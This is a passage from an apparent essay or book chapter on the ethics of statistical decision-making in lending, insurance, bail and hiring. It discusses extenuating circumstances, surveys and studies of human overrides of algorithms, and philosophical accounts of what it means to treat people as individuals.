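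The A-level episode is only a limited guide to loans and insurance. An A-level grade normally certifies work a pupil has already done, and Amina could have shown what she knew by sitting the exam. A lender has no such test for Nadia, who cannot show that she will repay a loan until somebody lends her the money.

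## The argument from extenuating circumstances

Nadia can explain why she missed two payments. Perhaps her employer paid her late. The application form doesn't record this, so the bank's formula gives her the same score as someone who forgot to pay. An *extenuating circumstance* is a fact about a person that makes their record less blameworthy, less predictive, or both. Many people think such facts make it unfair to decide by statistics alone.

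### Two versions of the argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Two people can have identical data and still differ in a fact that the data leave out.
2. That fact can affect how a decision-maker ought to treat each of them.
3. A statistic calculated from the data is the same for both.
4. The statistic alone should therefore not settle either person's case.

This argument is more modest than MP's complaint that an applicant is not the same person as anyone else. Someone who accepts the argument can let the bank start from what other borrowers did, as long as it also considers the applicant's own circumstances. MP's remark about Joel and Jing, by contrast, concerned the earlier employee's circumstances.

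The second step is ambiguous because a missing fact can matter in two ways. It can change how likely Nadia is to default or how much she is to blame for her record.

| Why Nadia missed two payments | Is she a better risk than her record suggests? | Is she less to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Her employer paid her late, and she has since changed jobs | Yes | Yes |
| Her employer paid her late and still does | No | Yes |
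| She forgot, and has since set up automatic payments | Yes | No |
| She forgot, and still pays by hand | No | No |

A bank that cares only about repayment has a reason to listen if Nadia has changed jobs or set up automatic payments, since either fact improves its forecast. It has no such reason if her employer still pays her late. She is blameless, but she will probably keep missing payments, and the bank will lose as much money as if she were careless. To help her, we would need a different argument, that people should not bear the cost of risks that aren't their fault, and we would have to decide who should bear it instead.

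Even when the argument is about probability, an excuse does not automatically make someone an exception. Of the 800 past borrowers who missed two payments, 15 percent defaulted. Some of those 800 must also have had employers who paid late, so the 15 percent default rate already reflects them. Nadia's excuse helps her only if borrowers with the same excuse defaulted less often than the rest, which is again a question about the right reference class.

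The facts missing from an applicant's file can also be unfavorable. If some members of a group are safer than its average, others must be riskier. Just as Nadia's file doesn't mention her employer, another applicant's file doesn't mention his gambling. People who appeal to extenuating circumstances rarely ask the bank to look for unfavorable facts.

The psychologist Gordon Allport defended a much stronger claim in the 1940s. He wrote that if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80 percent chance of reoffending. Allport thought anyone who knew all the causes in the boy's life could predict his future with near certainty. That may be true, but nobody on a parole board knows all the causes. If the members know only that he comes from a broken home, 80 percent is their best estimate. Allport's point is a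 reason to find out more about him, but not a reason to ignore the figure if they can't.

### Which data Americans think lump people together

*Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (Kiviat 2021) provides the best evidence on how ordinary people reason about missing circumstances. In February 2019, the polling company YouGov put Kiviat's questions to 1,095 adults chosen to represent the US population. Each respondent read about a car insurer that wanted to predict who would file claims and a lender that wanted to predict who would fail to repay on time. Both companies planned to charge riskier people more or turn them away.

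Respondents rated 16 kinds of data for each company on a five-point scale from "very unfair" to "very fair". They read that every kind helped to predict claims or defaults, according to the companies' statistical analysis. This is an advantage over the bail surveys, in which people may have rejected school grades because they doubted that grades predict anything.

| Type of data | Fair for a car insurer to use | Fair for a lender to use |
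|---|---|---|
| Speeding tickets | 75% | 33% |
| Credit report or score | 36% | 68% |

About three-quarters of respondents also approved of insurers using accident history and lenders using rent payments. A similar share thought it unfair for an insurer to use grocery purchases or for a lender to use race. Web browsing, social media activity and groceries ranked lowest on both lists, along with race and sex, although people choose what they browse and buy. Respondents therefore did not accept data just because it reflected a person's own conduct, even when they had read that it was predictive.

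Respondents were divided on many other items. Thirty-six percent thought it fair for a lender to count the addresses an applicant had lived at in five years, and 37 percent thought it unfair. Some insurers track how hard a customer brakes, accelerates and turns, and 20 percent of respondents called this very fair while 19 percent called it very unfair.

#### The reasons respondents gave

Each respondent also explained three ratings in their own words, two of them about changes of address. Those who thought a practice fair usually said the data were relevant. A few just cited the statistics, but most explained why the connection made sense. Some thought people would behave the same way in a similar situation, so someone who doesn't pay the television bill probably won't repay a loan. Others inferred a person's character, reasoning for example that someone responsible with credit would be a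 responsible driver. An inference about character can justify far more uses of data, because a "reckless" person might be reckless about anything.

Those who thought a practice unfair mainly complained that the data lumped together people who differ morally, though they sometimes also said the data were irrelevant. Someone with five addresses in five years might have been evicted repeatedly, or might have gone to college, joined the army and moved for a better job. Respondents also pointed out that people don't always control what appears in their records. Medical bills can lower a credit score, an ex-spouse can delay a childcare payment, and a freezing winter can make a heating bill unaffordable.

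The clearest contrast was between two uses of the same tracking device. Half of respondents thought it fair for an insurer to record how someone drives, but only about 30 percent thought it fair to record when they drive. Respondents often mentioned innocent reasons for driving at night but seldom for braking hard. "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer," one wrote, and added that the two should not be judged by the same criteria.

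Kiviat concludes that people object to being grouped with the wrong people, not to grouping itself. The large differences in how respondents judged different kinds of data support this. Three-quarters accepted insurers' use of speeding tickets, even though this also means predicting one driver's claims from other drivers' claims.

Some respondents complained about averages. One, who had moved often when young but had never failed to repay a loan, thought that counting moves might work for people in general but be grossly unfair to an individual. But even this respondent appealed to a history of repaying loans, which the lender could include in a better category.

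Kiviat reports which reasons were most common without giving counts, and she sorted the answers herself, so we don't know how large the majority was. The gap between the two uses of the tracking device may also arise because many people would rather not tell an insurer when they leave home.

#### What better grouping would achieve

Suppose an insurer responded to the complaint by separating shift workers from people who drive home from bars. If drunk drivers cause most of the claims at night, the shift workers' premiums would fall, and the original complaint would have been about accuracy. But darkness is dangerous for sober drivers too, and a drunk driver may hit a nurse on her way home. Her risk could easily stay higher than a daytime driver's, in which case the new category would save her little.

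Someone who still thinks she should pay no more than a daytime driver is arguing about blame. The survey doesn't show how many respondents hold this view, because it had no question about what an insurer should charge a blameless person who really is a higher risk.

### Exceptions in American insurance law

American policymakers have had to answer that question. Kiviat (2019), in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices*, studied a long-running dispute over car insurers' use of credit scores to set prices. Insurers began doing this in the early 1990s, and some drivers' premiums doubled. Kiviat analysed more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from hearings and meetings.

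Within a few years, most regulators accepted that credit scores predicted insurance claims, but they still wanted to know why. Insurers said that careless people both neglect their debts and drive badly. Some regulators preferred the explanation that people with little money have lower scores and also claim for minor damage that a richer driver would pay for out of pocket. Both explanations fit the same statistics, but regulators were much more willing to let insurers charge drivers extra for carelessness than for poverty.

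They also asked why people had low scores in the first place, and the answers included illness, divorce and job loss. State lawmakers responded by writing exceptions into the rules. NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2025) is a template for state laws from the National Council of Insurance Legislators. It requires insurers to make "reasonable exceptions" for customers whose credit information has suffered directly from any of these "extraordinary life circumstances":

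- a catastrophe declared by the federal or state government
- serious illness or injury, the customer's own or an immediate family member's
- the death of a spouse, child or parent
- divorce, or an interruption in alimony or support payments
- identity theft
- involuntary loss of a job for three months or more
- military deployment overseas
- any other event the insurer chooses to recognise

NCOIL adopted the act in 2002, expanded the exceptions in 2009 and readopted it in November 2025. More than 20 states have adopted a version with the exceptions, according to the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report SB 5409* (2021). Michigan, for example, has a very similar list in *The Insurance Code of 1956*.

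These exceptions are mainly about blame. A customer qualifies if an event damaged her credit, whether or not she is less likely to file a claim than other people with her score. Some qualifying events result from choices, since people usually choose to divorce and many soldiers chose to enlist. Kiviat infers that policymakers wanted to protect people who had made morally justified choices as well as people who had no choice.

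The customer must request an exception in writing, and the insurer may require independently verifiable documents and proof that the event had a "direct and meaningful impact" on her credit. It may also require her to apply within 60 days of the insurance application or renewal, and it need not grant an exception for an event it has considered before. The insurer must tell customers that exceptions exist and reply within 30 days of receiving sufficient documents. NCOIL does not define a "reasonable" exception, so two insurers could treat the same illness differently.

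The act also contains exceptions that customers don't have to request. Insurers may not count medical debts against a customer if the credit report identifies them as medical. If several mortgage lenders check someone's credit within 30 days, the insurer may count only one of the checks, because comparing mortgages is sensible. Automatic exceptions are much easier on customers, but they work only when the relevant fact is already in the file, and credit reports don't record, for example, that a customer's husband was dying when she stopped opening the mail.

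Exceptions also cost money. If an insurer waives a $200 surcharge for 5 of every 100 customers, and those five do cost $200 more each to insure, the other 95 must each pay about $10.50 more. Kiviat points out that policymakers excused people whose low scores were due to bad luck but did not take discounts away from people whose high scores were due to good luck. For example, a driver whose parents paid off his credit cards keeps his lower premium.

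### One hundred applicants with the same file

Insurers can ask for documents because anyone can claim to have been ill. Whether the claim is true also matters for prediction. In an invented example, 100 loan applicants have identical files showing missed payments. Sixty fell behind because of an illness from which they have recovered, and 3 of them (5 percent) will default. The other 40 fell behind out of habit, and 17 of them (42.5 percent) will default. The bank can't tell the two groups apart, so it estimates a 20 percent risk of default for all 100 and, with a cutoff of 10 percent, refuses everyone.

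The 60 ill applicants have a strong complaint. If the bank knew about their illnesses, it would lend to them, and 57 would repay. The score's 20 percent default rate is accurate for the 100 applicants as a whole, but not for either the ill applicants or the habitual late payers taken separately.

If the bank adds a question about illness to the form, some of the 40 may falsely say that they were ill too. The answer becomes less informative as more of them do so. The table covers the case in which those who make the false claim are as likely to default as the rest of the 40.

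| Habitual late payers who plead illness | Everyone who pleads illness | Expected defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| 9 | 69 | 6.8 | 9.9% |
| 20 | 80 | 11.5 | 14.4% |
| All 40 | 100 | 20 | 20% |

If half of the 40 falsely plead illness, the default rate among everyone who pleads it is 14.4 percent rather than 5 percent. The bank then refuses them all, including the 60 who told the truth. It can accept every plea only if no more than nine of the 40 lie.

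So an applicant who gives an excuse is still compared with other people. The bank has to judge her excuse by what happened to others who gave it, and it can refuse her the loan because of their dishonesty.

Asking for a hospital letter helps. Suppose 54 of the 60 people who were ill can produce one, and so can 2 of the 40 habitual late payers, who were in hospital for an unrelated reason. The 56 people with letters default at about 6.3 percent, and the bank lends to them. But 6 people who were ill have no letter, perhaps because they never saw a doctor. They are now in a group with 38 habitual late payers, which has a default rate of 37.4 percent. The bank used to put these six people's risk of default at 20 percent, so the new procedure has made them look much worse.

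Verifying an excuse helps the bank less when the excuse affects only blame. Suppose the illness is chronic, and the ill applicants and the habitual late payers both default at 20 percent. A genuine hospital letter would then not help the bank predict repayment. If it lent £5,000 to each of the 60 out of fairness, 12 would default, and it could lose up to £60,000. There may be a good case for helping people with chronic illnesses to borrow, but the bank's other customers could reasonably ask why they, rather than taxpayers, should pay for it.

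### The broken leg

The standard example of a fact that should override a statistic comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, for outcomes such as whether a prisoner would stay out of jail on parole. When both used the same information, the clinicians never did better. In 1966 Jack Sawyer reviewed studies in which clinicians had extra information, such as interviews, and still found no evidence that they did better than the formulas.

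Meehl accepted that a formula could miss something important. The encyclopedia entry *Paul Meehl* describes his example, in which a formula gives a man a 90 percent chance of going to the movies, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The formula did not take the broken leg into account, so the clinician should obviously ignore its prediction.

The broken leg is convincing because it is easy to verify and has a large, well-understood effect. In 1954, a man in a hip cast could hardly sit in a cinema seat. Broken legs are also rare, which explains why nobody had put them into the formula. Most extenuating circumstances are less clear. A lender often can't check whether stress at work caused a missed payment, and doesn't know how much that stress affects the next payment.

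Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust later replied to Meehl's own example. According to the research digest CogSci Summaries, they accepted that a clinician who spots a rare fact can beat the formula, but found that clinicians who use their own judgement "identify too many 'exceptions'" and are less accurate overall than if they had always followed the formula.

Suppose the formula gives 1,000 people a 90 percent chance of going to the movies, and two of them have broken legs. A clinician who makes an exception only for those two gets two more predictions right than the formula. But suppose he also makes exceptions for 100 people who look tired, and 85 of them go anyway. He gets 15 of those 100 predictions right, while the formula gets 85 right. Overall, he makes 68 fewer correct predictions than the formula.

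He was right that tiredness matters. In this example, 15 percent of tired people stay at home, compared with about 10 percent of people in general. His mistake was to treat tiredness as decisive. A loan officer could make the same mistake with Nadia's late wages. Taking them into account might lower her estimated chance of default from 15 percent to 13 percent, which would still be above the cutoff.

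### Overrides in bail and hiring

Courts and employers that use algorithms usually let someone override the algorithm's decisions, so researchers can check whether human exceptions improve them. The most detailed study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm recommended whether to release each defendant before trial, and the judge could disagree for any reason.

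Judges overrode the algorithm in 18 percent of cases. They released 54 percent of the defendants it recommended detaining, and detained 12 percent of those it recommended releasing. Because the algorithm recommended release in most cases, slightly more than half of the overrides went against the defendant. Court staff could also recommend an override, and nearly all their recommendations were for harsher treatment. People who want a human to consider their circumstances presumably hope for mercy, but a human may also notice things that count against them.

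A judge who releases more defendants will usually see more of them miss court or get arrested again, however well the judge chooses. To find out whether the overrides were accurate, the researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had chosen which 80 percent to release.

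This was difficult because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the results of judges who released almost everyone to estimate how the defendants whom stricter judges detained would have behaved.

On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of rearrest or missed court dates by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better, figures that Angelova and colleagues also report in the journal version of the paper. Nearly 70 percent of judges did no better with their overrides than if they had flipped a coin.

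The more accurate and less accurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used, but they seem to have differed in how they used the other information. In a survey, the more accurate judges said they gave much more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the less accurate ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had committed a serious violent crime while on release, which had nothing to do with those defendants' own circumstances.

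These findings support a limited version of the argument from extenuating circumstances. Some unrecorded facts improve predictions, and some judges can recognise them. But defendants do not choose their judge, and most judges in this city made predictions worse.

The study is not a good test of what happens when a judge listens to someone's explanation, because the judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant no questions. The study also has no bearing on blame, because the law allowed these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a crime.

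Some overrides had little to do with the defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before a competitive election, so a high-risk defendant's chance of an exception depended partly on how close the election was. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

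Evidence from hiring points in the same direction. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the results but could hire an applicant with a weaker score over one with a stronger score. An earlier version of the paper reports that the test increased new workers' time in the job by about 15 percent across 131 locations. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Because this finding compares managers, it does not show that every exception was a mistake, and a manager who rarely makes exceptions may make very good ones.

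Experts sometimes have good reasons to depart from a rule. Angelova and colleagues mention research in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because doctors know when the guidelines don't apply. In child welfare, caseworkers who override risk scores may make decisions more accurate and reduce racial disparities.

Governments often assume that a human reviewer will catch the exceptions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight and concludes that most research contradicts this assumption. Green still thinks that governments should respond to individual circumstances, which a fixed rule can't do. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its reviewers improve the decisions,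 and get public approval for the plan before going ahead. The bail study suggests that such evidence should cover individual reviewers as well as their average, since the few who are good at it can't be identified from the average.

### A right to be an exception

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) propose a legal right for people with unusual cases. At present, an organisation can defend its algorithm by showing that it is accurate on average. Under the proposal, the organisation could not presume that the algorithm suits a particular person. Before harming anyone on the algorithm's advice, it would have to take reasonable care to rule out that the person is an exception, with more care required for more serious harms.

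They give several reasons why a model may fit someone badly. The data may include too few similar people, the model may be too simple, or the circumstances may have changed since training. The relevant fact may also be missing from the data, as it is for the 60 applicants who had been ill.

The organisation would have to consider three things:

- **Harm:** how badly the decision could hurt the person.
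- **Individualisation:** how much relevant information about the person the model uses.
- **Uncertainty:** how unsure the prediction remains after the model has used that information.

More information can remove some uncertainty but not all of it. The bank could learn from a hospital letter that an applicant had been ill, but no document would reveal that she will lose her job next spring. Cen and Raghavan use the extreme example of a state locking up a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. Even if the prediction used every fact available at birth, so much could still change that nothing would justify the punishment.

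The right would not let people cancel a decision just because they dislike it. Nor would they have to prove that the algorithm was wrong, which is often impossible. A defendant in jail, for example, can't show that she would have come to court. Cen and Raghavan give the example of an algorithm that makes each recommendation by flipping a coin. A court should not use it for sentencing, even in the cases where it happens to be right.

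A challenge would have three stages. The person would first argue that the organisation had neglected harm, individualisation or uncertainty. The organisation could answer that a better procedure would cost too much or harm others disproportionately. The person could still win by proposing an alternative without those drawbacks. For example, a refused applicant might suggest that the bank ask for hospital letters.

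One reason to protect exceptions from algorithms in particular is that many organisations may use the same algorithm. Suppose a recovered patient applies to five banks. If each has its own loan officer, and each officer independently has a 30 percent chance of believing her, she has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one loan. If all five use the same score, she gets five refusals. Human inconsistency usually counts as a fault, but here it gives her several chances, as it does habitual late payers.

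Cen and Raghavan offer no measure of harm of their own and do not specify how much certainty a given harm requires. They advise caution when a prediction is uncertain, but in a bail case, releasing the defendant out of caution may endanger a potential victim. The three factors mostly concern how well the organisation can predict, so they offer little to an applicant with a chronic illness who really is likely to default through no fault of her own.

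Courts have protected exceptions most strongly when the punishment is most severe. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences in *Woodson v. North Carolina*, because the sentencer must consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime before imposing a death sentence. In 2012 the Court applied similar reasoning to mandatory life sentences without parole for juveniles. In these cases, extenuating circumstances matter because they affect what the offender deserves, even if they don't change the risk of another crime.

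Eric Loomis had less success in Wisconsin. Prosecutors charged him in connection with a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to lesser offences. The judge consulted a commercial risk score, whose method was a trade secret, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to an individualised sentence. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court rejected the argument, partly because he could have denied or explained any of the information that went into the score.

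Cen and Raghavan object that this puts an enormous burden on the defendant. The opportunity to explain had some value, since Loomis could have told the judge about circumstances the questionnaire had missed. But neither Loomis nor the judge knew how the company calculated the score, so the judge could not have worked out how much a good explanation should change it.

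## What it means to be treated as an individual

Eric Loomis also objected that his risk score described a group rather than him. MP had much the same objection to comparing a loan applicant with other borrowers. It rests on a short argument:

1. A decision about me should depend on facts about me.
2. What other people did is not a fact about me.
3. What other people did should therefore not decide my case.

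### Where the argument goes wrong

The conclusion follows only if statement 1 requires a decision to depend on nothing but facts about me, and that requirement is too strict. A blood test shows a patient's sugar level, which is a fact about her, but her doctor knows the level is dangerous only because of what happened to other patients. Nobody complains that the doctor has failed to treat her as an individual. Nadia's missed payments are like the blood test result if Schauer was right that all evidence about individuals rests on generalisations.

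On a weaker reading, facts about me should play some part in the decision. This is much more plausible, but the bank already meets this standard by counting Nadia's missed payments. So does an insurer that looks only at a driver's age and sex, since these are also facts about the driver. People who make the complaint usually want to exclude facts like age and sex, and they need a different reason for that.

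Statement 2 is nearly right. Nadia deserves no credit or blame for her group's 15 percent default rate, because it changes when strangers repay or default, even if she does nothing. Someone might still say that belonging to a group with that rate is a fact about her. The rate can also be good evidence about whether she will default, just as yesterday's weather is evidence about today's.

Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, gives an example that suggests judging people by their groups is not always wrong. A five-year-old who has lost her mother in a crowded grocery store sees someone in an official-looking uniform and expects them to help. She knows nothing else about the person, and any other employee would do just as well, but she does nothing wrong in expecting their help.

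Beeghly also discusses a complaint like UT's, that it is wrong to reduce a person to a number. When the American government interned Miné Okubo's family in 1942, officials replaced the family's name with No. 13660, which was degrading. But a teacher who grades exams labeled "Student 61" and "Student 4" uses numbers to be fair.

"Treating people as individuals" has two meanings, which Eidelson separates in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* with an example about dogs. A town that gives every dog a safety test, rather than banning certain breeds, treats each dog as an individual, but only in the sense that it looks more closely at each one. People who complain that a decision didn't treat them as individuals usually mean something more, that the decision-maker failed to respect them. Philosophers disagree about what that respect requires.

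### A careful driver of 19

Tom is 19, drives carefully and got his licence a year ago in an American state where insurers may take sex into account. In this invented example, a quarter of young men are reckless and have a 50 percent chance of making a claim each year. The others, including Tom, have a 10 percent chance. The average is 20 percent, so at $6,000 a claim, the insurer expects to pay out $1,200 a year for each young man.

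The insurer could learn more from Tom's claims history, or from a device that records his braking and speed. The device gives a favorable report on 90 percent of careful drivers and 20 percent of reckless ones.

| What the insurer knows about Tom | Estimated chance of a claim | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| He is a 19-year-old man | 20% | $1,200 |
| He has also driven for a year without a claim | 16.3% | $975 |
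| The device has also given him a good report | 11.6% | $695 |
| He is definitely one of the careful ones | 10% | $600 |

Each new fact brings the estimate closer to what Tom really costs, though even the 10 percent in the last row is the rate for careful young men in general.

If Tom pays $1,200, half of it covers the driving of other young men. This describes his grievance better than saying he is a different person from them. Whether the insurer has failed to treat him as an individual depends on whose account of individual treatment we accept.

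### Using all the information

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed the simplest account in 2011. According to his definition, which Beeghly quotes, we treat someone as an individual if and only if we consider all the relevant information reasonably available to us, "statistical or non-statistical".

An insurer that charges Tom $1,200 fails this test if it could easily have checked his claims or offered him the device, and passes if neither was practical. The account requires decision-makers to use both a person's own record and comparison with others, so it does not favour the record over the comparison.

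Since December 2012, following the Court of Justice's *Test-Achats* judgment, insurers in the EU have had to ignore sex when they set premiums. If sex still helps to predict accidents after an insurer has considered everything else, then by Lippert-Rasmussen's definition the judgment makes insurers treat drivers less as individuals, though many people who welcome the judgment would say the opposite.

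Information can also be unavailable for bad reasons. In 1965 the managers of Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter, told employees not to serve troublemakers, and the employees took this to mean anyone who looked queer. Beeghly imagines an employee who could let a teenager stay to find out whether he really is disruptive, but who might be fired for it. If that risk is enough to make the information count as unavailable, the employee can refuse to serve the boy and still count as treating him as an individual.

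Beeghly's other example is a man on a passing bus who thinks the protesters outside are degenerates but says nothing. The more sheltered his upbringing, the less he could have known about them. That makes it easier for him to meet Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of treating people as individuals, but Beeghly thinks he still wrongs them.

Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, repeat Eidelson's objection that the account turns a particular way of wronging someone into a general duty to handle evidence carefully. An insurer that ignores an engineer's report on a bridge makes the same mistake as one that ignores Tom's clean record, but only Tom can reasonably feel slighted.

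### Giving weight to a person's choices

Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that the duty is to respect something about people rather than to avoid generalising about them. What deserves respect is their autonomy, the capacity to shape their own lives. Eidelson sets two conditions:

- **Character:** a decision-maker must give reasonable weight to evidence of how the person has used that capacity, if the evidence is relevant and reasonably available.
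- **Agency:** a decision-maker who judges the person's choices must not belittle their capacity to make them.

Beeghly illustrates the agency condition with a woman at a party where there is a baby. A guest who expects her to pick it up because biology forces women to love babies is denying that she has any choice. She still has one if the guest thinks only that women tend to love babies. The insurer's estimate for Tom easily meets this condition, since a 20 percent chance of a claim does not treat his driving as settled.

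Eidelson's account comes closer than Lippert-Rasmussen's to the popular preference for judging people by their own record, because it requires the insurer to consider how Tom has driven in his year on the road. But it also lets the insurer use other information, since respect, according to Eidelson, "never requires excluding true and relevant facts". Once the insurer has given Tom's clean year its proper weight, it can charge him $975, and under Eidelson's account he has no complaint about the extra $375.

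Eidelson thinks that information about groups can be necessary for understanding an individual's choices. In a society with racial bias, the same school record may reflect more effort from an applicant who faced more obstacles. A university that refused to consider race could misjudge what each applicant had achieved.

Munch and Knudsen doubt that autonomy explains what it means to be treated as an individual. Someone who wrongfully locks you up violates your autonomy, but you would hardly complain that they had ignored your individuality. Munch and Knudsen think agency matters instead, meaning the ability to act on one's own beliefs, desires and intentions, and that evidence about a person should track it.

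They compare two cases. Parker, who runs admissions at a college, rejects Muhammad's application because his name suggests that he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. In an emergency room, a father with a sick son grabs the first person he sees in a white coat. Both men rely on a generalisation, but doctors wear white coats and treat sick children for the same reason, which is that both are part of their job. Muhammad's race does not explain his future choices in this way.

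By this standard, Tom's braking is good evidence because it reflects how he chooses to drive. It is much less clear that his date of birth is good evidence. But people often don't know why two things are correlated. Low credit scores, for example, are evidence of agency if they reflect carelessness but not if they reflect poverty. A car insurer can't use Munch and Knudsen's account to decide whether to consider the scores until somebody establishes which of these they reflect.

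Munch and Knudsen also do not always accept a judgment based on a person's own record. In another version of the story, Muhammad has committed petty offences such as painting graffiti, but only because he fell in with a bad crowd, and going to college is certain to put him back on track. Parker rejects him as a petty criminal. The offences are part of Muhammad's record, yet Munch and Knudsen think Parker has mistaken what the group did together for what Muhammad would do by himself. They accept that the offences might count against him if he knew what he was getting into when he joined the group.

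### Who should bear the cost

Tom's objection to paying for other men's driving is about money as much as respect. Several writers think the right to be treated as an individual is partly or wholly about who should bear such burdens.

Barbara Underwood's article *Law and the Crystal Ball* (1979) was an early comparison of statistical prediction with individualised judgement. According to Jorgensen, Underwood thought that factors beyond a person's control were the greatest threat to autonomy and were especially undesirable where people value autonomy highly. Underwood also warned against using some factors that people can control, namely behaviour we normally regard as private.

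Underwood's reasoning favours using part of a person's own record. It would let an insurer consider Tom's speeding, but it weighs against using his age or, for example, whom he goes out with in the evening. It is less decisive for car insurance than for prison, where a person's freedom is at stake. It also leaves open who should pay for the accidents that the excluded factors would have predicted.

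Jorgensen gives burdens a more central place. She argues that the right to be treated as an individual is a right to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law, and that wrongdoing by some people does not justify extra burdens on others who resemble them. She rejects the idea that the right entitles people to more personal treatment, because a statistical program with a large database can make very personal judgements. She also doesn't think it is just a right to be presumed law-abiding, since that would offer no protection to a convicted person at sentencing.

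This is why Jorgensen requires that people be able to anticipate and avoid the factors that the police and courts use to predict crime. She adds that any extra burden people cannot avoid must bring those same people even greater benefits. These conditions rule out age, sex and race. Jorgensen also excludes neighbourhood, income, education and previous contact with the police, because using them would further burden people who are already victims of injustice. She favours using conduct for which people are responsible rather than their own record as such, which includes previous contact with the police. She allows the police and courts to learn from other people's behaviour which conduct predicts crime.

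Excluding age would make predictions less accurate. Jorgensen herself cites a 2018 study in which a simple formula using only date of birth and number of previous convictions did better than COMPAS, which can use up to 137 facts about a defendant. Without age, a 60-year-old man whose five convictions all date from his twenties could be rated as dangerous as a 25-year-old man with five, unless the formula also counted the years since his last offence. Jorgensen accepts that the remaining factors may predict too poorly to be worth using against street crime. She is more hopeful about financial crime, partly because the suspects are usually well off and extra scrutiny burdens them little.

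She applies her account mainly to criminal law, and Tom's case shows why it is hard to extend to insurance. Suppose 10 of every 100 customers of his insurer are young men, and the other 90 each have an 8 percent chance of making a claim. If the insurer ignores age and sex, everybody pays $552. Tom saves $648 and now pays slightly less than he costs. But each of the other 90 pays $72 more, and they are no more responsible than Tom for other young men's driving. Until the insurer can identify the reckless drivers, other customers have to pay for them.

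Hinsch argues that a practice of treating some people worse is wrongful discrimination only if it imposes unreasonable burdens on them. A burden is unreasonable if the practice's benefits cannot justify it in a comparison that gives at least equal weight to the interests of the people burdened. Hinsch does not favour a person's own record or require evidence to track agency. A good predictor need not cause what it predicts. Irregular eye movements, for example, predict schizophrenia very well but do not cause it.

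Hinsch thinks it matters how many organisations follow the same practice. If one insurer overcharges Tom, he can go to another, but if they all do, he may be unable to afford to drive to work. This makes sense for premiums but is less convincing for Muhammad, whom Parker rejected because of his race. Hinsch thinks that a lone employer who refuses to hire women acts objectionably but does not commit the special wrong of discrimination, and the same would apply to Parker if no other college did the same. Muhammad could still say that Parker had not treated him as an individual.

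Hinsch does not specify how much weight to give each side's interests. People can reasonably disagree about that, so Hinsch would leave the basic terms of anti-discrimination policy to elected legislatures instead of courts.

### Judging each case on its merits

None of these accounts requires a human to make the decision, but Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. Binns describes individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them.

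This gives no advantage to a person's own record, because a formula that scores only Tom's braking still generalises from drivers who braked the same way.

One reply is that people generalise too. An underwriter who interviews Tom and finds him sensible draws on her memories of other sensible young men. This reply seems right when the task is to predict accidents. The evidence on overrides in bail and hiring gives little reason to think she would predict better than the formula.

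Binns's position is stronger when the decision involves more than prediction. Suppose Nadia missed her payments because she was paying for her mother's funeral. Somebody has to decide whether that was a good enough reason, and data on past defaults can't settle it. A language model can now read her letter of explanation, so defenders of human judgement can no longer argue that computers can't take in unusual facts. They need to argue that a person should take responsibility for the moral decision.

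Binns identifies two problems with relying on human judgement. It must be balanced against consistency and non-discrimination, which favour treating similar cases alike. Organisations may also apply it unevenly. For example, if a bank has enough staff to review only one refusal in twenty and picks the applicants who complain most articulately, only those applicants receive individual justice.

### A system that knows far more

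Now suppose Tom's insurer can access his phone and knows every trip he takes, how well he sleeps, what he buys and what he writes to his friends. It estimates his risk at very nearly 10 percent and charges him a little over $600. As MP would point out, it still compares him with strangers, but he no longer pays much for their recklessness.

This also meets a standard that Jorgensen discusses. She suggests that it is reckless to harm someone intentionally because of a belief that a little more information would overturn. Two extra facts reduced Tom's estimated risk from 20 to 11.6 percent, so the estimate from age and sex was fragile in this way. An estimate based on everything he does would be much more stable.

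Lippert-Rasmussen's definition would require the insurer to use all this information, provided it was relevant and reasonably available. But according to Jorgensen, Lippert-Rasmussen also pointed out that more personal treatment can leave people worse off and conflicts with other principles of justice, such as sharing burdens fairly. In Tom's case, the reckless quarter of young men would each have to pay about $3,000.

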